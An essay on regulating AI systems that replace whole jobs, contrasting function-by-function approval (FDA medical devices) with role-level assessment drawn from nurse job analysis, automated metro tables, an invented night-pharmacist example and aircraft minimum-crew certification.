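# Certifying AI systems that take over whole roles

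## Why approving separate functions does not approve a role

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, person or organisation meets a stated standard, as when a garage inspects a car's brakes and lights and certifies it as roadworthy. Most countries certify machines and people through separate institutions. Officials who approve machines check that an object does what its maker claims, while those who license people decide whether the public can rely on someone to do a job, including the parts that nobody thought to write down. An AI system that takes over a whole job is a machine, but most of what is worth knowing about it is what licensing boards try to find out about people.

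Authorities usually approve machines in quantity through type certification, or type approval. They approve a design, and owners may then use every copy built to it. Nobody crash-tests each car sold in Europe, because an authority has already approved the model. For many products, assessors work from the intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer declares. The EU's AI Act also relies on this concept. A thermometer sold for roasting meat may be very accurate, but nobody has checked whether it works for taking a child's temperature. Professional licensing, by contrast, allows a named person to practise an occupation, and the regulator can restrict or withdraw the licence. A nurse cannot lend her licence to someone else, and a nursing board can suspend it after a complaint.

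A function is one defined thing a system does, with a stated input and output. A smoke alarm has one function, with smoke as the input and noise as the output. A duty is something the holder of a role must see to whether or not anyone asks, as a lifeguard must watch the water even when nobody calls for help. A role is a bundle of duties that one post holds over a period, including the judgement of which duty comes first. A lifeguard's role includes watching the swimmers, dealing with children who run on wet tiles and responding to thunder. It also includes deciding to let the children run because a swimmer has gone quiet. A regulator could approve a drowning detector, a running-child detector and a storm alert, each on good evidence, and still not have approved anything fit to do the lifeguard's job.

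### How the FDA approves medical software

Medical software in the United States is a clear case of approval by function. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it under a framework modelled on the one for hardware such as pacemakers. *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), the FDA's guidance on products that do several things, defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", which may be all or part of the intended use. Software intended to store, transfer and analyse data therefore has three functions, while software intended only to analyse data has one. FDA reviewers examine only the functions that need review before sale, though they may also ask whether an unreviewed function makes a reviewed one less safe or less effective. The guidance has no step for judging whether all the functions together amount to a clinician's work.

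*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools by late 2025, mostly for well-defined tasks. By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of all the listed devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That route suits narrow products, because the maker of a new nodule detector can compare it to an older one, while the maker of an AI clinician has no earlier AI clinician to use for comparison.

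A single generative model can interpret laboratory results, dose drugs and counsel patients on managing a disease. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, thinks this makes it more like a practitioner than a device, and he and his colleagues would license it. The FDA could in principle treat the model as three functions and ask for evidence on each, but it has no ready category for a model that does all three and decides when to move from one to another. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist at the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor". He added that it can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure, because that is an intended use. His programme will show how much of a role fits inside one intended use.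 He wants an AI agent that does what a cardiologist could do over the phone, including raising a dose, and ARPA-H requires the teams building it to apply to the FDA within 24 months of the contract award.

The company UpDoc describes its software as an "agentic" clinical platform, meaning that it plans and carries out several steps by itself, but the FDA cleared it in December 2025 as a dose calculator. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it under "Calculator, Drug Dose". According to the FDA's summary, a clinician sets each patient's insulin plan in a web portal, and the patient reports meals and glucose readings by typing or talking and receives instructions under that plan. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes this as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. It is unclear whether this counts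 as a generative AI clearance. The law firm McGuireWoods says the software uses patient-facing language models, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had yet to authorise a generative AI device.

The FDA knows that approving separate functions is a poor fit for generative AI devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its central idea is to assess these devices roughly as medicine assesses doctors, who are tested on a sample of their competence and then supervised at work because no exam can cover every case they might meet. Innolitics reports that the paper proposes testing ten elements, including dosing arithmetic, knowing when to escalate, and staying within scope over a long conversation. One element is agentic conduct, which covers planning within safe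 limits, noticing that a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that for many devices the agency might compare performance with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician.

This is a real but tentative step towards assessing roles. The proposed risk grid still places functions one at a time, by how independently each acts and how bad a wrong output would be. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, for example, ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency proposes no distinct framework for agentic systems and that formal policy may be months or years away. The agency also left open whether it has the legal power to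 do any of this. Some legal experts have raised this concern about devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### What the separate approvals leave out

Suppose a hospital buys software with sound approvals for checking doses, flagging allergies, spotting drug interactions and answering patients' questions. The hospital then proposes to let the software run the pharmacist's evening shift. Those approvals may not cover the shift, for four reasons.

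Whoever fills a role must also choose what to do next. A hospital pharmacist checks each order's dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. US hospital inspectors expect that review before nearly every drug reaches a patient, but *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes an exception for acutely ill patients whom the wait could harm. Approving a system for each of these checks establishes that it can determine whether an order is right, but not that it can choose which of forty orders to review first or which one should not wait for review.

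Duties also compete for time. In a survey reported in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, Nebraska pharmacists attributed most of the errors and near misses they described to workload, which made them rush their checks. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* describes how rising prescription numbers push pharmacists back towards dispensing, even as their profession takes on consultations and clinical responsibility. Heavier workloads do not always go with more errors, though. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* found no obvious connection between doctors' prescribing workload and their error rate at one Chinese hospital. Software does not tire and can run in many copies, so part of this problem may disappear, but the people who work with it still have limited attention. If one function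 calls a nurse about every allergy flag, it takes her attention from another that calls her about every overdue dose. A reviewer who approved each function alone would not have seen this conflict.

Errors carry over through a shift. A wrong weight entered at six o'clock makes every weight-based dose wrong until somebody catches it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that language models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the text they are working from. Telling a model to check itself did not fully fix this. Letting it see only its most recent turns helped a good deal in a test on Gemma 3 12B, but that suits only work in which nothing from earlier matters later, unlike a hospital shift. Gemma 3 12B is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and current systems may be much less affected. A reviewer who tests each function from a clean start will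 not find out whether they are.

Finally, some duties appear in no specification. A pharmacist might notice that three odd orders in one evening came from the same new doctor, and call the ward to ask whether he is coping. No manufacturer would list this as an intended use, so no reviewer would test for it, and a system that never did it could still perform every approved function correctly. People outside a job can't easily guess how much of it consists of such duties.

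### The case that a role is only its tasks

A reasonable objection is that a role may be nothing more than a long list of tasks, so an incomplete list can be fixed by adding to it. Examiners can test how a system chooses its next order by giving it forty orders and seeing which it takes first. They can also test whether it notices a struggling colleague, once someone has thought to include that task. The FDA's proposed test of agentic conduct already takes this approach, turning planning and stopping for a human into items that an examiner can score. Licensing examiners also test human candidates on only parts of the job and infer the rest.

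Linked errors do not, by themselves, defeat the plan of testing every task. The chance that at least one task in a shift fails is never more than the sum of the tasks' individual failure probabilities, even when one failure makes another more likely. With a hundred tasks that each fail once in 10,000 attempts, at most one shift in a hundred contains a failure. The rates do have to be that low. If each task fails once in a hundred attempts and the failures are independent, about 63 shifts in a hundred contain at least one.

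The argument can fail if it uses the wrong rates. The sum is a valid ceiling only if each *p<sub>i</sub>* is the failure rate in the middle of a real shift, with other work waiting and earlier mistakes still in the record. A rate from a clean test bench is usable only if it stays the same under those conditions. A correct answer that arrives too late must count as a failure, so the examiner must know what else was going on. The list of tasks must also be complete, including choosing what to do and noticing what needs doing, because the sum leaves out the risk from any unlisted task. If all of these conditions hold, testing every task is enough and the role needs no separate approval.

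Whether approvals of separate functions add up to approval of a role probably differs from job to job. Economists who study automation debate a related question. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models whether a person or an AI system should do a given task, and explicitly leaves aside how tasks make up a job. Other work accounts for the links between tasks. Employers bundle tasks when the cost of coordinating separate pieces outweighs the gain from dividing the work more finely. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes how AI can pull one task out of a weak bundle, while tasks that strongly depend on each other stay together. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating one step depends on whether the neighbouring steps can go to the same AI system. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) draws on such research to warn that a score that treats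 tasks as independent will misjudge which jobs are open to automation.

These studies measured productivity and employment, not safety. They support the modest conclusion that jobs differ in how cleanly they divide into separate tasks. A queue of unrelated customer enquiries may be close to a pure list of tasks, but the pharmacist's evening and the lifeguard's afternoon are not. An applicant should therefore have to show that a particular role is only its tasks, and a regulator should not assume this of every role.

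### The parts of an approval

Approving a role has to begin, before any testing, with a description of its duties, the conditions in which the holder performs them, and the decisions the holder makes without being told. The next step is to set the standard the system must meet, which aviation authorities, road regulators, professional boards and rule-makers for general-purpose AI have each approached differently. The regulator then needs to determine what kind of evidence can measure performance over a whole job and how much of it to demand. The system starts work under supervision, with permission that widens as its results come in. Someone must answer for what it does and for the residual duties, which are the former role holder's duties that the system does not perform and another person has to take on. The last step is monitoring after approval, backed by the power to withdraw that approval.

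## Describing a role so that it can be assessed

Licensing boards use a method called job analysis, or practice analysis, to describe what a job consists of, which they need to do to set a fair exam. Analysts observe or question people who do the job, list its activities, and ask a large sample of workers how often each activity comes up and how much it matters for safety. The answers help the board decide how much of the exam to give each part of the job.

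A regulator could start the same way with a role that an AI system will take over, but would then have to take two steps that an examiner does not. First, it would pair each duty with each of the conditions in which somebody performs it, since a duty that is easy on a quiet night may be impossible in a power cut. Then it would assign each pair to the system, to a named person or to nobody.

### How nursing boards analyse a job

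The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which writes the licensing exam for American nurses, usually repeats its job analysis every three years because the work changes. For NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), staff interviewed nursing leaders about where the profession was heading. Ten nurses on a panel then each asked at least four newly licensed colleagues to log what they did at work. The panel used the logs, job descriptions, performance evaluations and their own knowledge to write 149 activity statements at roughly the same level of detail. NCSBN split these across six versions of a survey, sent it to 23,747 newly licensed nurses and analysed 3,897 replies.

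The nurses rated how often they performed each activity, how important it was to patients' safety, and how much clinical judgement it required. NCSBN's definition of clinical judgement includes working out which of a patient's problems comes first. Approvals of separate functions leave out something close to this.

The ratings would need some changes before a regulator could use them for a machine. On a five-point scale of importance, even the lowest-rated activity averaged 3.35. Nurses may be right that nearly everything they do is important, but this gives a regulator little help in deciding what to examine most closely. The judgement ratings add little, since they correlated with the importance ratings at 0.95. It might work better to ask what would happen to patients if nobody performed the duty for one night. Frequency also depends on the workplace. On a scale from zero to five, the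 lowest average frequency was 0.59 among all nurses, but 1.96 among only those whose workplaces did the activity at all. A hospital should therefore survey the shift it wants to replace, including its experienced staff. NCSBN's respondents had worked as nurses for an average of 6.6 months, which suits an entry exam but not a description of what experienced nurses do.

A gap in the list also matters more for an AI system than for a nurse. If the panel forgot an activity, a new nurse would probably still learn it from a colleague. More than half of the respondents had worked with an assigned mentor, for about ten weeks on average, and another third had done a formal internship. An AI system may have no such colleague, so if its specification leaves out a duty, there may be nobody on the ward whose job is to notice.

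### Crossing duties with conditions

A list of duties describes only an ordinary day. To cover unusual conditions as well, the analyst draws a table with duties down the side and operating conditions across the top. Operating conditions are the places, times and circumstances in which a system is approved to work. In each cell, the analyst answers one question, such as who checks prescriptions when the computers are down.

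If the answer is a person, the cell contains a residual duty. "Nobody" can also be a sensible answer, since a hospital may decide that nobody needs to tidy the stock records during a fire. The applicant still has to write "nobody" in the cell so that the regulator can disagree. An empty cell is worse, because it probably means no one has considered the question.

### The railway table

Metro railways have worked this way for years. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62267 (IEC, 2009) sets safety requirements for automated urban trains, with separate safeguards for opening doors, closing doors and detecting fires. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints the standard's table of twelve basic functions and who performs each at five grades of automation. At grade 0, staff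 do almost everything. At grade 3, the system drives but an attendant rides on the train, and at grade 4, no staff need be on board. The version below leaves out grades 0 and 2 and merges a few rows.

| Function | Grade 1: driver | Grade 3: attendant on board | Grade 4: no staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route and distance between trains | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System |
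| Acceleration and braking | Staff | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | System | System |
| Passenger doors | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Preventing injuries between cars or at the platform edge | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Safe conditions for starting | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service, supervising their status | Staff | Staff | System |
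| Detecting and handling emergencies, including evacuation | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

At grade 4 the system is responsible for the doors, and explaining what that involves takes several pages of guidance. The train may enable its doors only when it is stationary, braked and correctly lined up with the platform. If something blocks a closing door, the system must stop and reopen it. After a set number of failed attempts, an alarm goes to the control room and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. That person must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue. So a person still supervises the doors remotely when something goes wrong.

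Evacuation changes even more. An attendant can walk through the train, calm people down and lead them out. If there is no attendant, the Office of Rail and Road expects the operator to have a plan, with timings, for emptying a train anywhere on the line, and the plan must be at least as effective as having staff on board. Passengers need a two-way voice link to the control room from every carriage, and it has to keep working when the power fails. If somebody forces a door open, the train must make an emergency stop, alert the controllers so that other trains can stop too, and cut the electricity supply. An intercom, sensors, the controllers and whoever travels to the stranded train now do what one attendant used to do.

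The regulator also mentions matters that a driver's presence covers only indirectly, such as noticing track defects and severe weather or responding to how people behave. The table has no row for these, but some appear later in the guidance as new procedures. For example, because no driver is watching the line, a railway that has stopped unattended running for more than 24 hours must check for obstacles before unattended trains can carry passengers again. It must send a train along the whole line, either with staff on board or empty and unattended at a speed slow enough to stop short of an obstacle.

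The table lists functions against grades of automation, and the surrounding text covers conditions. A companion standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), classifies functions as mandatory or optional for each grade, and treats normal running, degraded modes and emergencies separately. It leaves each transport authority to analyse the hazards of its own line. Aviation regulators have a comparable list for judging a pilot's workload. Such lists may be easier to complete for a metro than for most jobs, because a metro runs on closed track and metro operators have had more than a century to learn what goes wrong.

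### Why lists miss duties

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the version in the manual, from work as done, what people do on shift. A manual may tell a pharmacist to handle orders in the sequence they arrive, but she first looks at which ward sent them, because staff on one ward mark an order urgent only when it is. She might leave this out of a survey because she no longer notices doing it, or because it breaks a rule.

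Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see it through indicators such as a finished object or a straining muscle. Sometimes people see the product but not the worker, as when guests enjoy a clean house and ignore the cleaner. The worker can also be visible when the product is not, as the podcast Talking About Organizations puts it in its summary. For example, people can see a pharmacist working on the phone, but if she talks a junior doctor out of a bad order, the only sign of what she achieved is that he doesn't place it. NCSBN's panel worked largely from logs, job descriptions and evaluations, which record what somebody had already decided to count. An analyst who relies on them will tend to miss what the hospital misses.

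The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining duties are often the hardest ones, and nobody has checked that they make a sensible job for one person. The operator is also supposed to take over when the automation fails, but gets less and less practice at doing so. In a recent economic model, described in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a worker whose tasks AI has absorbed needs only enough skill to check the end result. Employers may save money by hiring such workers, but this would make the problem worse, because someone who can check a finished list of doses can't necessarily work out the doses by hand during an outage.

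Driverless taxis are a simple example of how removing a post can reveal one of its duties. A human taxi driver would get out and shut a door that a passenger had left ajar, though no driving test covers this. Waymo's current cars have ordinary doors and will not move if a passenger leaves one ajar. 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars* describes a pilot programme in Atlanta in which the delivery company DoorDash alerts nearby couriers, at least one of whom was offered around $10 to close a door. In Los Angeles, gig workers get between $20 and $24 for the same task, according to InsideEVs. The companies told reporters that open doors are rare, and Euronews (2026) reports that future Waymo vehicles should have automated doors.

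Waymo's engineers clearly knew about doors, since the car checks them before it moves, but they left closing them to the passengers, and some passengers don't do it. On a normal day, an open door costs a few dollars and delays the car. During a large power cut in San Francisco, traffic lights failed and Waymo cars sat in intersections waiting for remote help. Some riders walked away without closing the door properly, so those cars could not have left even after help came. A list with the single entry "doors" would not have revealed this problem, but a table with a column for power cuts might have.

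### Deciding where to divide a role

If the system can't perform every duty, someone has to divide the role, and some divisions are worse than others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a person with one task or take it over and leave the person with the other. A bundle is weak if separating the tasks is cheap and strong if it is expensive. In a strong bundle, the person keeps the whole job.

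In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano describes three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks. The first is unpredictable demand, as when a routine query turns delicate halfway through. When his co-author Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialised model for two years, a manager said that splitting the delicate work from the routine work would mean switching between AI and humans too often. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The third is difficulty in measurement. If a human signs a document drafted by AI and it turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to say whose contribution failed.

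Garicano is concerned with who keeps their job, and much of his evidence is anecdotal. His three conditions are still useful to a regulator, because splitting duties in a way that is expensive for an employer is often also dangerous for a patient. Information can be lost at every handover between system and person. If two duties form a strong bundle, the applicant should give both to the system or both to a person, or else show that the handover works.

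However, a strong bundle may not stay strong. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can change which tasks are grouped into a job without automating any of them, just by reducing how much context is lost between tasks. He also finds that protecting a bundle can preserve the more expert job but eliminate a less expert one that used to include the automated task. This matters if the hospital's plan gives residual duties to a pharmacy technician, because her job may be eliminated next.

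Garicano gives another reason for keeping people in some cells, and it has little to do with skill. No contract covers everything, so somebody needs the authority to decide what it leaves open, such as whether the electrician or the plumber works on a wall first when both need it on the same day. He thinks an AI system could acquire this authority in principle, but that the licences, courts and registries that give it to people have no equivalent for AI yet. A regulator who agrees will expect to see a person's name wherever instructions conflict.

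### An invented example: the night pharmacist

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to take over from its only night pharmacist. The hospital, the system and all the numbers here are invented. The system can read orders and patient records, talk to the wards and unlock the emergency drug cabinet. A pharmacist is on call at home, and a senior nurse runs the building overnight as site manager.

Observation and a survey identify eight duties, and the hospital rates each by how often it arises and how much harm a failure could do. The pharmacist makes about thirty entries a night in the controlled-drug register but challenges a prescriber only twice. Challenging prescribers still deserves more scrutiny, because an unchallenged overdose can kill, while a wrong entry usually means an hour of recounting for somebody.

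The hospital also picks five conditions. These include a surge, such as 40 orders in an hour after a coach crash; an outage of the records and ordering software; missing records, so that nobody knows a patient's history; and conflicting instructions, such as two doctors wanting different doses. Eight duties under five conditions make a table of 40 cells, with the residual duties in bold.

| Duty | Normal | Surge | Outage | Missing records | Conflicting instructions |
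|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking prescriptions | System | System | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** |
| Answering wards | System | System | **On-call pharmacist** | System | **On-call pharmacist** |
| Ordering the queue | System | System | Nobody | System | **On-call pharmacist** |
| Releasing emergency stock | System | System | **Site manager** | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** |
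| Noticing patterns | System | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | System |
| Challenging prescribers | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** | **On-call pharmacist** |
| Controlled-drug records | System | System | **Site manager** | System | System |
| Handover | System | System | Nobody | System | **On-call pharmacist** |

The system covers 19 cells, people cover 16, and five are not covered by anyone. The system performs seven of the eight duties on a normal night but none of them in an outage. An applicant who had tested only normal nights could honestly report that it performs seven of the eight.

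The on-call pharmacist has one duty on a normal night, three in an outage and six when instructions conflict. She will sleep through much of most nights and then have to do the hardest work at short notice and out of practice, a problem Bainbridge described. If she also covers two other hospitals that use the same software, one fault could cause an outage at all three and give her nine duties at once. Putting her name in a cell of the table does not show that she has time for the duty or settle whether she is legally answerable for it.

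The regulator should then go through the cells marked "nobody". The hospital wants to mute pattern alerts in a surge so that they don't distract the nurses, and for one night that may be reasonable. Leaving out the handover after an outage is harder to defend, because the morning team would take over patients who had received drugs that no one can account for. The site manager could easily fix this by keeping a paper log, which would make that cell a residual duty too.

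The table also shows a bad division of duties. On a normal night the system checks prescriptions and the on-call pharmacist challenges the doctors, but these duties are a strong bundle. A pharmacist who has checked an order herself knows why it worries her and can answer the doctor's questions, whereas one who has just been woken has to read the whole case first or repeat an objection she only half understands. The hospital could let the system call the doctor directly and bring in the pharmacist only if the doctor insists on the order. The hospital would then have to show that doctors take the system's calls seriously at four in the morning.

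Abnormal conditions can also occur together. A surge can arrive during an outage, with half the patients' records missing. The four conditions have 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible combinations, including the normal night when none occurs, so a complete table would have 8 × 16 = 128 cells. Few hospitals would fill that in, and each cell given to the system needs its own test results. It is more practical to add only the combinations with a common cause. For example, a flood could easily cause both casualties and a power cut.

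The hospital also needs a way to find duties missing from the table. It could run the system alongside the pharmacist for some weeks while an observer records everything she does that fits none of the eight duties. The observer can ignore it if she lends a porter her phone charger, but if she tells the porter that the drug fridge on the third floor has been running warm, the hospital needs to add a ninth row to the table.

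## Aircraft type certification and the attempt to remove a pilot

A table of duties and conditions does not specify how well the system must perform in each cell. Aviation authorities set numerical limits for equipment failures and rely on expert judgement for the crew's workload. They have also studied whether an airliner could fly with fewer pilots, one of the best-documented attempts to remove a person from a safety-critical role.

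### How a design gets its certificate

The manufacturer and the authority first settle the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet. For a large airliner in the United States, most of these rules are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can add special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover. They then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, such as through calculations, inspections, simulators or test flights. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on system failures, describes one acceptable method and lets applicants propose others.

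Under that method, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. They classify these failures by how bad the effects would be. The class determines how often a failure is allowed to occur, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of that type will fly.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest allowed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
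| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

There is no limit on how often failures with no effect on safety may occur. Catastrophic failures must stay within a rate limit, and the design must also ensure that no single fault can cause one.

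The figure of one in a billion comes from British officials' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Adding up every possible system failure to check the total was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

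10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour

The total is only as reliable as the list of failure conditions, as with the shift of a hundred tasks. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the total that the British officials had in mind. The FAA treats the numbers as an aid to judgement and will not accept a calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Engineers calculate these failure rates from the reliability of components and how they are connected, because nobody could fly a test aircraft long enough to observe them.

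Software needs a different kind of evidence because it does not wear out as a pump does. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The process has to be stricter when the effects of a failure would be worse, so the industry standard for software, DO-178, has levels that run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Development assurance is evidence of how carefully people built the software, but it does not directly measure how often the software will fail.

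If the authority is satisfied, it issues the type certificate, which includes operating limitations. Later design changes need separate approval. The safety analysis assumes that crews and mechanics will follow the approved procedures.

### Why the method needs a list of failures

This approach suits equipment whose failures engineers can describe in advance. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. The system's software may be very complicated, but only a few kinds of failure matter, such as raising a false alarm, giving misleading information or no longer predicting. Engineers can classify these failures without knowing which line of code would cause them.

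Engineers must also consider how failures combine. Two minor failures may be catastrophic together, and one broken sensor may send wrong data to several systems. Aircraft certification is therefore stricter than approving each function alone, but engineers still have to be able to name the functions and the ways each can fail.

The FAA exempts certain escape and emergency lighting equipment from its general rule on failure probabilities because it has not been able to define suitable evacuation scenarios. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. A regulator could do the same for some duties of an AI system. Nobody can list every way a pharmacist's call to a doctor might go wrong, but a regulator could require that an AI system making such calls always give its reasons and that the doctor always be able to reach a person.

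The calculations also leave out pilots, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a number on the probability of crew errors. If pilots can recognise a failure and deal with it without too much extra work, analysts may assume that they will. Pilots and human-factors specialists review that assumption, sometimes in a simulator, but it can still be wrong. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots did not respond to a faulty flight-control system as Boeing had assumed. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clearer documentation of failures and of pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

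An airliner's safety depends partly on its pilots, for whom there is no failure rate figure. This causes little trouble while they stay in the cockpit, but a proposed replacement for one of them has no figure to match.

### The minimum crew rule

Authorities assess the pilots' work under a separate rule. Section 25.1523, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a minimum crew that is sufficient for safe operation, given each member's workload, how easily the crew can use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 25, App. D* (2011) lists six functions that the assessment must cover:

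- controlling the flight path
- avoiding collisions
- navigation
- communications
- operating and monitoring the engines and other systems
- command decisions

The list dates from 1965, and CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 25* still listed the same six functions in June 2026. The equivalent European specification, CS 25.1523, also uses them.

The last item, command decisions, differs in kind from the other five because it has no stated input or output. A command decision might mean diverting for a sick passenger or leaving a radio call unanswered until the aircraft is under control. The appendix also lists ten workload factors, including the number and urgency of procedures, the mental effort of diagnosing a fault, tasks that take a crew member away from their seat, emergencies that lead to other emergencies, and the loss of a pilot. Several of these concern duties that compete for one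 person's attention.

The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993) explains how to show that a crew is large enough, and the FAA still lists it as active. It grew out of the earlier removal of the flight engineer from a new generation of jets. In 1981 a presidential task force examined whether two people could fly those jets safely, and it recommended, among other things, that the FAA complete its guidance on crew size.

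Analysts can begin by estimating how much of the available time each task takes, in emergencies as well as on routine flights. Most often, they compare the new cockpit with one already proven in service. The FAA warns that this comparison may be less useful if the new design greatly changes the pilots' duties or the level of automation. It makes its final decision only after qualified pilots have flown the aircraft, and it strongly recommends including airline pilots who fly similar aircraft every day.

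The test flights should resemble ordinary working days. Crews work a realistic roster and fly through busy airspace, at night and in bad weather. Some equipment is out of order at departure, as airlines' rules sometimes permit, and the testers then simulate further failures. The programme must show that if one pilot is incapacitated at any point in a flight, the rest of the crew can land safely. Observers record errors and missed communications, while the pilots rate their workload on questionnaires. The FAA accepts coarse rankings because people and test conditions vary too much for precise measurements. In the end, the certification team must agree that properly trained pilots can do all the work.

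The test flights are the part of aircraft certification closest to watching a pharmacist through a whole night shift. Their results depend heavily on expert opinion, and a team of experts can agree and still be wrong. They also rely heavily on pilot licensing. The flights show whether trained pilots have the time and means to make good decisions, but licensing examiners have already judged whether those pilots decide well. If an AI system made the command decisions, a workload questionnaire would reveal little about the system, so the regulator would have to examine its decisions directly.

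Part 25 does not forbid an airliner with a single pilot, but the FAA says it has been reluctant to approve one. The agency cites American records from January 1980 to July 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all of which the FAA attributes to having only one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. Accident records may exaggerate this difference, because they might omit a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers, but it is still large enough to explain the FAA's caution.

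Smaller aircraft can already have a minimum crew of one. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes several small jets with this approval. A lone pilot may fly the HondaJet, for example, only if the autopilot works and the checklists for normal and emergency procedures are on board. Authorities accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people. For large aircraft, European operating rules require two pilots on commercial flights even if the aircraft's certificate would allow one, so removing a pilot would also require changing those rules.

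### The European study of smaller crews

Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps, so a long flight needs fewer pilots on board. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned a study from a consortium led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. The study used an equivalence standard, which requires a system to be at least as safe as the people it replaces.

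Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, worked through 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, and asked what would change in each if one pilot was asleep. This is much like filling in the hospital's table one cell at a time. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey with about 6,300 respondents, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. Four of the problems they found matter most for other roles.

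**Incapacitation.** Pilots watch each other for signs of illness or confusion, though no checklist includes this. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that measures every form of incapacitation, and judged that sensors do not yet match a human colleague, who can notice sweating or an odd remark and ask about it. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would take longer to notice a problem, and cargo flights may have no attendants.

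A pilot's sudden collapse may be easier to guard against than subtle incapacitation. The single-pilot report by Rutten and colleagues cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. Halved, because airliners carry two pilots, that rate is still more than 20 times what the FAA allows for a catastrophic system failure. But if an automatic landing system took over and failed in only one such emergency in a thousand, and the two failures were independent, the combined rate would be well within the limit. Subtle incapacitation is thousands of times more common. Survey respondents noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, although the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include severe tiredness. Most of these cases would not cause a crash, but an automatic landing system is of little use if nothing detects that the pilot needs help.

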